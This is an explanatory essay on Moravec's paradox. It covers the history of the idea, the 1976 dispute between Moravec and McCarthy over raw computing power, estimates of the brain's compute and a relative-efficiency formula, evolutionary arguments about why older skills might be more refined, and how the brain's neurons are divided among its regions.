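# Moravec's paradox and how the brain's efficiency relative to machines varies by task

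## The paradox and what "efficiency" means in it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines mastered reasoning tasks people find hard, such as checkers and proofs in logic, before the perception and movement people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec thought it arose because natural selection has had far longer to improve perception and movement than abstract reasoning. If so, the human brain is an excellent computer for some tasks and a poor one for others, and the amount of machine computation needed to replace a person depends on the task. This matters for forecasting because some of the best-known predictions about AI, including Moravec's own, are based on when computers will reach a single estimate of the brain's computing power.

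### The observation and its forerunners

*On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes the passage from *Mind Children* in which Moravec says it is "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give one the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it works only because a much older store of unconscious knowledge about seeing and moving supports it. He concludes that abstract thought "is not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". The paper is written as a dialogue with a former student, who rejects that last claim. The student and Moravec disagree partly about how much computation reasoning needs, whether a person or a machine does it.

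In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls seeing this contrast in the laboratory in the early 1970s, when groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to the computers that ran their reasoning programs. On pure reasoning, the programs did about as well and as fast as first-year students. When they had to control an arm and a camera, even the best programs needed hours to find and pick up a few toy blocks, and many attempts failed.

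The idea was already old. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, traced it to the decade after 1955, when one group of researchers worked on recognising characters, speech and images while another worked on games, theorems and puzzles. Newell (1983) described a "myth" that the higher reasoning functions were fairly easy to automate and the functions people share with other animals were very difficult. He presented it as a by-product of the split between the two groups and did not endorse it. Marvin Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), pointed to a 1956 program that found proofs in mathematical logic that were quite hard for college students, and argued that researchers needed to understand ordinary common sense before they could ask good questions about genius. Minsky's *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of the 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, suggests that the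 pattern surprises people because "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

Common sense does not fit the simple version of the paradox, in which reasoning is easy for machines and perception is hard. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) listed common-sense reasoning with seeing and hearing as the tasks that had proved hardest to automate. The early successes in reasoning came in closed problems with fully stated rules.

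The pattern itself is also in doubt. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate each one for difficulty to people and to machines, and plot the two ratings against each other. Researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices, and once those are dropped, the remaining tasks will show the pattern the paradox predicts. This criticism seems right if the paradox is taken as a law about all tasks. It does not affect the narrower claim that, for particular pairs of tasks, machines need far more computation for the one people find easier, and that is the claim that bears on the brain's computing power.

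### The dispute over raw power

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that most AI researchers in the 1970s thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theory was missing. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, joked that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

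Moravec (1976) attacked that belief in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. The standard computer in AI laboratories, the PDP-10, executed about a million instructions per second. Moravec estimated that it was 1.6 million times too slow to do the work of human vision, or 100,000 times too slow after allowing for shortcuts. He separately estimated that the whole nervous system was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, based on 40 billion neurons that could each change state a thousand times a second. He compared AI to early aviation, when engines were too weak for their weight. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote, and he argued that engineers can refine a design more easily once they have a clumsy aircraft that works.

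McCarthy replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false". Yet he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec was asking for.

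McCarthy also used Moravec's own figures to argue that faster computers would not be enough. By those figures, a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, to fully process one picture of a million pixels. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would cut the wait to about nine hours. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec could run the program on a single picture, wait, and show everyone the result.

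That argument shows that slow hardware could not be the whole explanation, but it leaves out how people develop programs. Nobody gets a vision program right at the first attempt, and a researcher who waits two days for each picture can run fewer than two hundred trials a year. Moravec's paper had argued that with more computing power, researchers could compare competing schemes by experiment and build on whichever did best.

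Neither man changed his position much. When Harvard University Press asked McCarthy about the manuscript of *Mind Children*, he recommended publication. The notes filed with his letter as *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) call the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". McCarthy (2007) still held in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

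### Brains and computers in the same units

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals, and the human brain contains roughly 100 billion of them. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down its output fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction where the end of that fibre meets another neuron. The arriving spike can release chemicals there that make the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with the activity of the neurons on either side.

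The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet, a few millimetres thick, that forms the brain's outer surface. Some of its regions deal mainly with sight, hearing or touch, and others mainly with movement. The rest is association cortex. The cerebellum is a smaller, densely packed structure beneath the cortex at the back of the head. Neuroscientists have long linked it with the timing and coordination of movement, but it also contributes to other abilities.

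A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Moravec used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and counted 1 MIPS as 10^6 operations per second. An instruction is not quite a FLOP, since many instructions only move or compare data, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

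The largest of those uncertainties is the brain's computing power. The most common way to estimate it is to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive, and then by some number of operations per spike. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, uses 10^14 synapses, between 1 and 100 spikes per second and about one operation per spike, which gives 10^14 to 10^16 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods of estimation, and found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance. His best guess is near 10^15. For scale, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do roughly 10^14.

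Carlsmith's range will serve as the yardstick throughout, and it is a loose one. Its top is ten thousand times its bottom. Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers lightly, is a philosopher by training, and reports no consensus among neuroscientists. He puts the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent, so he does not rule out a figure a million times his best guess. The estimates also take for granted that the computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs. And they concern what is *enough*. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge: the count tells a builder that so many bricks will do, and leaves open how many fewer might have done. (What "matching the brain" should mean is a further difficulty.)

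### Relative efficiency

With a figure for the brain in hand, it is possible to say exactly what it would mean for the brain to be better at one task than another. Take a task T, and let M(T) be the running cost of the best known program for it: the operations per second that the finished program uses while it does T as well and as fast as people do. "Best" here means cheapest to run. Let B be the brain-compute figure. The relative efficiency of the brain at T is then

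E(T) = M(T) / B

A value near 1 means that a computer needs about as much computing power as the whole brain supplies to match a person at the task. A value far below 1 means that a small program can match a person, even though the person has all of B available.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best program for identifying birds by their song needs 10^12 FLOP/s to match a good birdwatcher, and the best program for some card game needs 10^6 FLOP/s to match a good player. With B at 10^15, birdsong has a relative efficiency of 10^-3 and the card game 10^-9. With B at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the values are 10^-1 and 10^-7, and with B at the top, they are 10^-5 and 10^-11. The individual values are uncertain, but their ratio is always a million because B cancels. A claim that the brain is better at one task than at another therefore holds despite almost any error in B, while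 a claim that the brain is close to the best possible at a task depends on an accurate value of B.

A value can be low because the brain devotes only a small part of itself to the task, though it uses that part well, or because it devotes a large part and wastes most of it. Under the formula, both are poor use of the brain's capacity, since in both cases a person cannot use the remaining capacity for the task. We need evidence about which parts of the brain do what to tell the two cases apart.

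M(T) is also only an upper bound on the computation the task requires, because someone may later write a program that needs less. If the birdsong program is rewritten to run on 10^10 FLOP/s, the relative efficiency of birdwatchers drops a hundredfold even though the birdwatchers haven't changed. McCarthy expected this to happen often. He took heavy computation as a sign that a program's designers did not understand the mechanisms a task requires. Chess programs, he wrote, made up for a missing mechanism with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. He predicted human-level chess programs that would use far less computation.

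This makes comparisons between tasks less reliable, even though B cancels out of them. Programmers may have spent decades trimming one program and only just got the other to work, in which case part of the gap between the two reflects how much work has gone into each. B has a similar weakness because it is also an estimate of what is enough. Overestimating M(T) makes the brain look more efficient than it is, while overestimating B has the opposite effect.

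A more serious limit is that M(T) is undefined until some program matches people at the task. In 1988 no program came close to a one-year-old's perception and mobility, so Moravec could not measure M(T) for those skills, the larger of the two quantities in his paradox. He instead estimated it by extrapolating from computer-vision steps roughly equivalent to what the retina does.

### Running, learning and building

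The word "easy" in the paradox covers three quantities. The first is the resources used to perform the task, which is the quantity in the formula. The second is the computation and experience needed to acquire the skill. The third is the time engineers took to build a system that worked. The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* suggests that Moravec's original point was probably about amounts of computation, and that people now use the name for something else.

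Training an image recognition network can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, a neural network for classifying photographs, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. On a computer of Moravec's day, with a speed of a million operations per second and unlimited memory, classifying one photograph would take just under three hours, and training the network would take more than 300,000 years. In a sense, both sides of the 1976 dispute were partly right. As McCarthy said, a machine of that speed could have recognised the object in a picture, slowly, given the right program. But researchers eventually got that program by training it, and training was out of reach by an even larger margin than the one Moravec complained of.

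The third quantity depends on the other two and on many other factors. Erdil contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining each cat in a photograph, which they could not do as well as people until the 2010s. Multiplication needed no training because programmers could write down the rule. For vision, Narayanan notes that researchers had most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s, but the breakthrough came around 2012, once they began to use graphics chips. Much of that delay was spent waiting for training to become affordable, so it is weak evidence of the resources a finished vision system needs to run.

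The historical record that made the paradox famous shows how long programs took to develop, but a claim about the brain's efficiency depends on how much computation they need to run. If programmers got a task working at human level and speed on a 1-MIPS machine, running it takes at most about 10^6 operations per second, so with B at 10^15 the brain's relative efficiency on that task is at most 10^-9. If they failed on that machine, it doesn't follow that the task needs more computation to run, because learning it may have taken too much computation, or they may simply not have thought of the program.

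## Why natural selection might favour old skills

Moravec attributed the differences between tasks to how long natural selection had worked on each skill. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old" (quoted in Zador, 2019, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*).

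Animals of one species differ in how well they see and move, and they inherit some of those differences from their parents. An animal that spots predators sooner leaves more offspring on average, so the gene variants behind its better eyesight become more common. Mutation keeps supplying new variants, and the helpful ones tend to spread in the same way. Over enough generations, these small gains add up to a design that is hard to improve. Abstract reasoning has had few generations of such selection, so on this argument the brain should still do it badly.

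An earlier version of the argument considered how strong selection was as well as how long it lasted. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) argued that intelligence follows from mobility, because a mobile animal keeps meeting new situations, and in some of them a wrong move is fatal. Plants and adult sponges stay in one place and have no nervous system, and clams have a simple one. Most molluscs are shellfish that barely move, but octopuses and squid are highly mobile and evolved large brains and excellent eyes independently of vertebrates.

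### A timeline in generations

Selection acts once per generation, so the length of a generation matters as well as the dates. The table below uses 25 years for humans. For the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, estimates run from 15 to 26.3 years. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* uses three main values, of which 26.3 is the highest. For earlier primates, the table uses a range of 3 to 10.7 years. The lower figure is the average age at which New World monkeys first breed, and the upper is the generation time of living male baboons. Both come from *A comparison of humans and baboons*. The range for everything before the primates, 1 to 5 years, is a guess.

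| Event | Years ago | Approximate generations since |
|---|---|---|
| Early vertebrates | 500 million | 90–450 million |
| First four-limbed animals | 395 million | 70–350 million |
| Early placental mammals | 100 million | 10–50 million |
| First primates | 66 million | 6–20 million |
| Human and chimpanzee lines split | 7 million | 270,000–470,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 12,000 |
| Abstract thought, on Moravec's date | 100,000 | 4,000 |
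| Farming | 10,000 | 400 |
| Writing and written arithmetic | 5,000 | 200 |

Vertebrate vision is about 100,000 times as old as written arithmetic when measured in years. The ratio is higher when measured in generations, at least 450,000, because small animals breed sooner than people do.

Some very old brain circuits are still in use. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, proposes that early vertebrates came to steer by sight in two stages. At first, each eye sent signals to the opposite side of the tectum, a midbrain region that maps visual space. Each side of the tectum drove movement on its own side of the body, which turned the animal away from a threat. Later, the front part of the tectum gained connections to the other side of the body, which turned the animal towards prey. Neuroscientists have found the same circuits in every vertebrate they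 have examined, from lampreys (jawless fish) to mammals.

### What the genome can hold

Moravec's billion years of experience has to pass from parent to child through the genome, and the genome is small. Human DNA has about 3 × 10^9 positions, each with one of four letters. Each letter takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador puts the limit at about 1 gigabyte and Erdil at 400 megabytes, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

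A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. To record one connection, the list has to pick out the target neuron from 10^11 candidates, which takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. For 10^14 synapses the total is

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter of DNA described wiring and the list left out the strength of each synapse. (Zador says at least six orders of magnitude, which is slightly more than his own figures give.) The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as the human one, but it would still be too small by a factor of about 15,000.

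The genome of a very small animal has room for a complete list of its neural connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, which can be listed in fewer than 60,000 bits, or about 7 kilobytes. Within an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same in every worm. In a mammal, the genes have to carry rules for which types of cell to make, which types should connect, and how synapses should change with experience. A short rule can wire an enormous network. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" works for a grid of any size, although that rule alone would not produce a very capable brain. Rules can also produce quite specific behaviour. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

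Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. Evolution is the outer loop and adjusts the brain's wiring and learning rules over generations, while learning is the inner loop and adjusts the synapses within one lifetime. Erdil draws the same distinction but gives learning a larger role than Zador, who thinks most animal behaviour is innate.

Because of this limit, Moravec's phrase can't be taken literally: the genome has no room for a billion years of facts about the world. Selection can only have improved the brain's general plan, its learning rules and a modest stock of instincts. Some of those improvements help a single skill, as the wiring of the retina helps vision. Others, such as a better rule for changing synapses, would help with anything the brain learns, including chess. The more selection improved shared rules rather than single skills, the smaller the advantage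 that old skills have over new ones.

### Erdil's two conditions

A skill's age alone does not predict whether it is hard for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. Erdil therefore expects the brain to be highly refined only for skills that are old and also mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He thinks communication was not valuable enough until human culture began to develop rapidly, because an animal gains little from being good at it while the rest of its species is bad at it.

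Erdil's point seems too strong as a claim about all communication. Monkeys respond to the alarm call for a particular predator with the right escape for that predator (Barton and Barrett, 2025, *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*), and a monkey that misreads the call may die. The point is more plausible for open-ended language, which is of little use without a partner who has it too.

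A rough calculation shows that a skill's age and value both affect how far a gene variant that improves it can spread. If each copy of the variant leaves 1 percent more descendants than the alternative, then, ignoring chance, the ratio of the variant to the alternative grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. Over the 200 generations since the invention of writing, the ratio grows about sevenfold, so a variant that started at one in a thousand is still below one in a hundred. Over 4,000 generations, the same variant spreads to almost everyone. If the advantage is only 0.01 percent, the ratio grows by about half over 4,000 generations.

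Written arithmetic is therefore too recent for selection to have done much, especially since most people in those 200 generations never learned to write. The case is less clear for a skill that is 100,000 years old. That is long enough for a useful variant to spread, but a new circuit probably needs many variants, and each must first arise by mutation. Erdil notes that even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common among bacteria in a laboratory dish containing the drug, where resistance is enormously valuable.

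### Do heavily selected skills vary less between people?

Erdil also offers a reason why the paradox surprises people. He expects people to differ little in abilities that selection has worked on heavily. Nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's for genetic reasons, but he thinks one person could easily be ten times as productive in mathematical research. People judge how hard a task is by the gap between ordinary performers and the best, so muscle control looks easy and chess looks hard. Erdil uses the gap between the median person and the best, at equal training time, as a proxy for how little selection has refined a skill. The larger the gap, the sooner he expects machines to take over the skill.

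He offers no data for the proxy and says it does not always work well. Simple cases go against it. Almost every adult can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the game's low ceiling keeps the gap between the median player and the best close to zero. Yet selection never worked on tic-tac-toe, and a trivial program can play it. People also differ widely in how well they recognise faces and find their way around, though both skills are old and useful.

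The condition of equal training time is also hard to meet. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has had more than 100,000 hours of practice at seeing. Hardly anyone has spent that long on chess, so chess players may vary in skill partly because they are at an earlier stage of learning.

Measures of output can also exaggerate differences in ability. If research output is the product of five abilities, a researcher who is 60 percent better at each is about ten times as productive. Sprinting speed varies much less, but muscles and tendons limit sprinters as much as brains do, so the small variation in speed is weak evidence of how well selection has tuned the circuits that control running.

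Erdil's explanation of why some skills look easy holds up better than his proxy for selection. Skills that nearly everyone performs well do look easy, whatever the reason for the small gap. But a low ceiling on performance, long practice or the limits of the body can each produce a small gap without selection, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much selection a skill has undergone.

### When more time stops helping

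Erdil states openly that the evolutionary argument assumes selection did not reach the best available design early on. If it did, the next 100 million years of selection did not improve the design further.

A simple curve shows what depends on it. Let Q be the quality of the brain's design for a skill, as a fraction of the best that selection could reach, and let t be the number of generations for which selection has worked on it. Then suppose that

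Q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the number of generations selection takes to close about 63 percent of the gap between the starting design and the best one. Stronger selection makes τ smaller, and a more complicated design makes it larger. So τ represents Erdil's condition about value, and t represents his condition about age. The curve is only an illustration, and the values of τ in the table are invented.

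| Generations of selection | Q if τ = 1,000 | Q if τ = 100,000 | Q if τ = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (written arithmetic) | 18% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 4,000 (abstract thought, on Moravec's date) | 98% | 4% | 0.004% |
| 300,000 (since the split from chimpanzees) | 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 100 million (early vertebrates) | 100% | 100% | 63% |

With τ at 1,000, only a skill as recent as written arithmetic is less refined because it is new, whereas with τ at 100 million, age matters all the way back to the first fish. The middle column may be the most interesting. There, Moravec is right that the brain handles vision far better than reasoning, but wrong if he means that older is always better, because a skill that dates from early fish and one that dates from early monkeys would be equally refined.

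*A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (Nilsson and Pelger, 1994) calculates how long selection would need to produce one part of vision, starting with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and ending with an eye that has a focusing lens. Nilsson and Pelger found a route on which every small change, such as deepening the patch into a cup, lets the animal detect more spatial detail. According to *The Evolution of Complex Organs*, they allowed a change of only 0.005 percent in some length, width or protein density per generation. The total came to about 364,000 generations, over which changes of that size compound to a factor of about 80 million. At one generation a year, this is less than a thousandth of the time since the first vertebrates.

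That is good evidence that selection can perfect an optical instrument quickly, but weaker evidence about brains. Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports preliminary analyses that support their result, but gives the restriction to the eye's geometry as a possible limitation. Geometry leaves out the wiring of the retina and the parts of the brain that interpret the image. An optical design can improve in small steps, but a neural circuit may have to get worse before it can get better, and selection is bad at producing changes of that kind.

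The lamprey's nervous system is evidence that some of the circuits for movement also came early. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022), in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*, review decades of work on it, from the spinal networks that generate rhythmic movement to a simple form of cortex. They conclude that the basic organisation goes back to the ancestral vertebrate brain. These circuits may have lasted because they were already close to the best possible, and also perhaps because later parts of the brain came to depend on them, so that almost any change did harm.

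The best design also changed as animals moved into new surroundings. When vertebrates came onto land, the volume of space they could see grew about a millionfold, according to *Neuroscience needs evolution*, and they needed limbs with several joints and circuits to control them. Each change gave selection more to improve, so a skill such as reaching for food by sight has parts of very different ages. Erdil thinks long selection kept improving skills because AI systems perform poorly on some tasks. He concedes that this evidence is not decisive, and it could just as well mean that engineers have not yet found a good design that evolution found early.

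### How new is reasoning?

The other half of the argument, that reasoning is recent, depends on what counts as reasoning. Moravec reported in 1984 that crows and ravens have an intuitive sense of number up to seven, compared with three or four for people. New Caledonian crows choose tools that they will need later, although researchers disagree about whether the birds represent their future needs. Judging quantities and preparing for the future therefore do not require a human brain. Birds and mammals may have evolved these abilities separately since they last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, so the crows do not prove that human planning is that old. The clearly new part of reasoning is the use of symbols and exact rules, as in long multiplication or a written proof.

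Even the new part may run on old machinery, as when people use regions of cortex that evolved for other purposes to handle numbers. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain relies on any basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks. In the same spirit, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argue that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be considerably smaller. If reasoning inherits such well-made parts, its recent date matters less. But a part that selection refined for one job can be clumsy at another. The order of events has also been awkward for the 2022 paper, since engineers built fluent chatbots before they built robots that move as well as animals. (The chatbots did learn from text by people who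 already had bodies and senses.)

Selection also changed the human brain quickly by evolutionary standards. By Moravec's 1984 figures, a chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of a human's. If the common ancestor's brain was similar in size to the chimpanzee's, brain size tripled in 270,000 to 470,000 generations. At a steady rate, the brain would have grown by 0.0002 to 0.0004 percent per generation. Nilsson and Pelger's pessimistic estimate for the eye used a rate more than ten times higher, so selection could have enlarged the brain even faster.

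A brain can also grow without improving in design. Tripling the brain roughly triples B, so its relative efficiency at a task rises only if a machine would then need more than three times the computation to match the animal. The growth was also not limited to the parts of the brain used for reasoning. Barton and Barrett report that in apes the cerebellum expanded rapidly relative to the neocortex, the large part of the cortex that all mammals share. They also report that the visual areas beyond the first stage of processing are about seven times as large in humans as in macaque monkeys, while the first stage is only about twice as large.

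People can improve their reasoning without any genetic change. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compares 573 measured rates of cultural change, mostly in technology, with 283 rates of change in animals' bodies, and finds that culture changes faster per generation over every interval of time. Place-value notation, which a child can learn in a few years, makes multiplication much easier than Roman numerals do. The figure of 200 generations therefore understates how much arithmetic has improved. But a better method does not change how the brain is built, and someone with pencil and paper still works through the digits one by one.

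Barton and Barrett make the more basic objection that cognition did not evolve separately from the control of the body. They cite brain-imaging studies in which later visual areas also take part in working memory and numerical tasks, and they doubt that the brain separates seeing from thinking. They also describe experiments using a classic test of whether babies understand that a hidden object still exists. Babies who fail can pass if experimenters attach weights to their arms or stand them up, which should make no difference if the test measures a purely mental concept. Cisek holds a similar view and describes how, over its history, the nervous system extended feedback control further and further into the world.

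If they are right, abstract thought has no separate date of origin and should not have its own row in the timeline. The evolutionary argument can still hold if it is about tasks instead of faculties. No one multiplied ten-digit numbers before writing existed, so selection cannot have favoured people who did it well, whereas grasping a branch or noticing a snake affected survival over millions of generations. In this form, the argument predicts that the brain is inefficient at tasks unlike anything our ancestors had to do. It makes no clear prediction about planning a journey or working out what a stranger wants, because these tasks draw on both old and new abilities.

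## How the brain's neurons and energy are divided

If selection worked on perception and movement for far longer than on reasoning, one might expect the older skills to occupy most of the brain. They could account for anywhere from under a third to nearly nine-tenths of its neurons, depending on how much of the cerebellum deals with movement. The brain's energy is divided differently from its neurons.

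### Counting the neurons

In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues reported that the brains of four men had an average of about 86 billion neurons. The cerebellum held 69 billion, the cerebral cortex 16 billion, and all other structures less than 1 billion. The cerebellum has 80 percent of the neurons but only about a tenth of the brain's mass. The cortex has 19 percent of the neurons, but with the white matter beneath it (the bundles of axons that connect its regions) it makes up about 80 percent of the mass.

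Neurons are packed more densely in some parts of the brain than in others, so counting them in a few slices can give a misleading total. Azevedo's group avoided this problem by destroying the tissue's structure before counting. *All brains are made of this*, which draws on the same data, describes the method. A researcher breaks up a piece of preserved brain in a detergent solution, which bursts the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. The researcher mixes the liquid, counts the nuclei in a few small samples and scales the count up to the full volume. A dye marks every nucleus, and an antibody marks only those from neurons. If 200 millilitres of liquid contain a million nuclei per millilitre, and half of those are neuronal, the piece of brain had 100 million neurons. The results are similar to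 those from stereology, the older method of counting cells in systematically sampled slices.

The number of neurons in the human cortex is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in all three some people had about twice as many as others. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* gives estimates as high as 26 billion, depending on the counting method. Even at the highest of these figures, the cerebellum would still have more neurons than any other part of the brain. The cortex's share is not unusual for a mammal, since in most mammals the cortex holds between 12 and 25 percent of the brain's neurons.

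However, most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and have about four inputs each, while a large neuron in the cortex has thousands. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually count synapses, so they give the cerebellum far less weight than a count of neurons does.

### Dividing up the cortex

Many sensory areas of the cortex contain maps. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in a visual area, touch areas are laid out like the surface of the body, and hearing areas have maps of pitch. *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High* uses such maps to divide part of the human cortex into 117 regions, of which 57 are visual, 34 auditory, 20 bodily-sensory and 6 motor. Together they cover 47 percent of the neocortex, which leaves 53 percent as association cortex.

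David Van Essen and colleagues estimate that visual areas cover roughly a quarter of the neocortex in people and roughly half in macaques. In macaques, touch takes up about another tenth, movement a little less, and hearing only a few percent. The number of regions devoted to each sense does not show these shares, because regions differ greatly in size and the list splits the largest ones into several entries.

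Visual cortex takes up about a quarter of the human cortex and about half of the macaque's. It is still about five times as large in humans, because the whole human cortex has about ten times the surface area. Its share is smaller in humans because association cortex grew even more.

The comparison with other mammals also shows that the sensory and motor shares are not fixed by age. *Establishing neuroanatomical correspondences across mouse and marmoset brain structures* compares the mouse with the marmoset, a small South American monkey, by volume instead of surface:

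| Share of cortical volume | Mouse | Marmoset |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 10.9% | 38.1% |
| Bodily-sensory | 27.0% | 6.1% |
| Motor | 19.8% | 5.7% |
| Parietal association | 2.0% | 7.1% |
| Temporal association | 2.5% | 14.0% |

Touch and movement take up nearly half of a mouse's cortex but less than an eighth of a marmoset's. Both animals inherited these skills from the same early mammals, so the division seems to depend on how an animal lives at least as much as on how old each skill is.

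The 47 percent figure for people depends heavily on which areas are counted. Many of the mapped areas in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head, probably also take part in attention or planning. Counting only areas that deal mainly with one sense would give a lower figure. Barton and Barrett's doubts about separating seeing from thinking apply here too, because any border between sensory and association cortex is partly a convention.

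### The prefrontal dispute

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is the best-known part of the association cortex. Neuroscientists link it with planning, goals and rules. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it covers 29 percent of the cortex in people, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus macaques. For a long time, this larger share in people was a standard explanation of human intelligence.

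Neuron counts give a much smaller figure. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut one hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman's cortex into 101 slices and counted the neurons in each. They defined the prefrontal cortex as everything in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. This region, the first 17 slices, held 10 percent of the grey matter by mass and 7.6 percent of the neurons. In 2016, Mariana Gabi and colleagues used a similar border in several species and found that the prefrontal cortex held about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

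Chad Donahue and colleagues disagreed in 2018, reporting in *The prefrontal cortex* that the share of grey and white matter in the prefrontal region is 1.9 to 2.4 times as large in humans as in macaques, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as in chimpanzees.

Much of the disagreement comes from where researchers draw the border of the prefrontal cortex. A flat cut at the front edge of the corpus callosum is convenient because that structure is easy to find in any primate, but it leaves out any prefrontal cortex behind that edge. If the prefrontal cortex extends further back in people than in monkeys, the cut will miss some of its enlargement in humans. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes a wider definition under which the prefrontal cortex is 85 percent of the frontal lobe. Since the frontal lobe is 34 percent of the cortex, this makes the prefrontal cortex 29 percent of the cortex, the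 same as Brodmann's figure. The two sides also measure different things, since a region can gain volume or wiring without a proportional gain in neurons.

The prefrontal share matters less for comparing reasoning with perception than this argument suggests. *A Brain for Speech* concludes that in primates the prefrontal cortex grew together with the higher-order areas of the parietal and temporal lobes, while the sensory and motor areas changed less. Reasoning probably draws on the prefrontal cortex and these other higher-order areas. Even at 29 percent, the prefrontal cortex would have fewer than 5 billion neurons, compared with the cerebellum's 69 billion.

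### What counts as motor depends on the cerebellum

Suppose that every patch of cortex has the same density of neurons, so that the sensory and motor areas hold 47 percent of its 16 billion, or 7.5 billion. (Ribeiro and colleagues found that the density does vary, and that the back of the cortex, where vision begins, follows a different pattern from the rest.) The share of the whole brain that deals with perception and movement is then

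(7.5 billion + cerebellar neurons for perception and movement) / 86 billion

The share is 89 percent if the entire cerebellum is devoted to movement, as neuroscientists once assumed, 49 percent if half of it is, and 29 percent if a quarter is.

The lower figures look more likely. In 2011, Randy Buckner and colleagues scanned 1,000 people at rest and recorded which parts of the cerebellum and cortex rose and fell in activity together. Activity in most of the cerebellum matched activity in association cortex. In 2019, Maedbh King and colleagues scanned volunteers doing a wide range of tasks and found that parts of the cerebellum responded to language, memory and attention as well as to movement. Anatomy is also consistent with the lower figures, because some compartments of the cerebellum exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex instead of the motor cortex.

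The cerebellum's surface is also larger than it looks, because it is folded much more finely than the cortex. Martin Sereno and colleagues reconstructed it in 2020 and found that the human cerebellum would unfold to nearly 80 percent of the area of the cortex, compared with about a third in a macaque. This difference would be hard to explain if the cerebellum only controlled muscles, because people do not have many more muscles than macaques.

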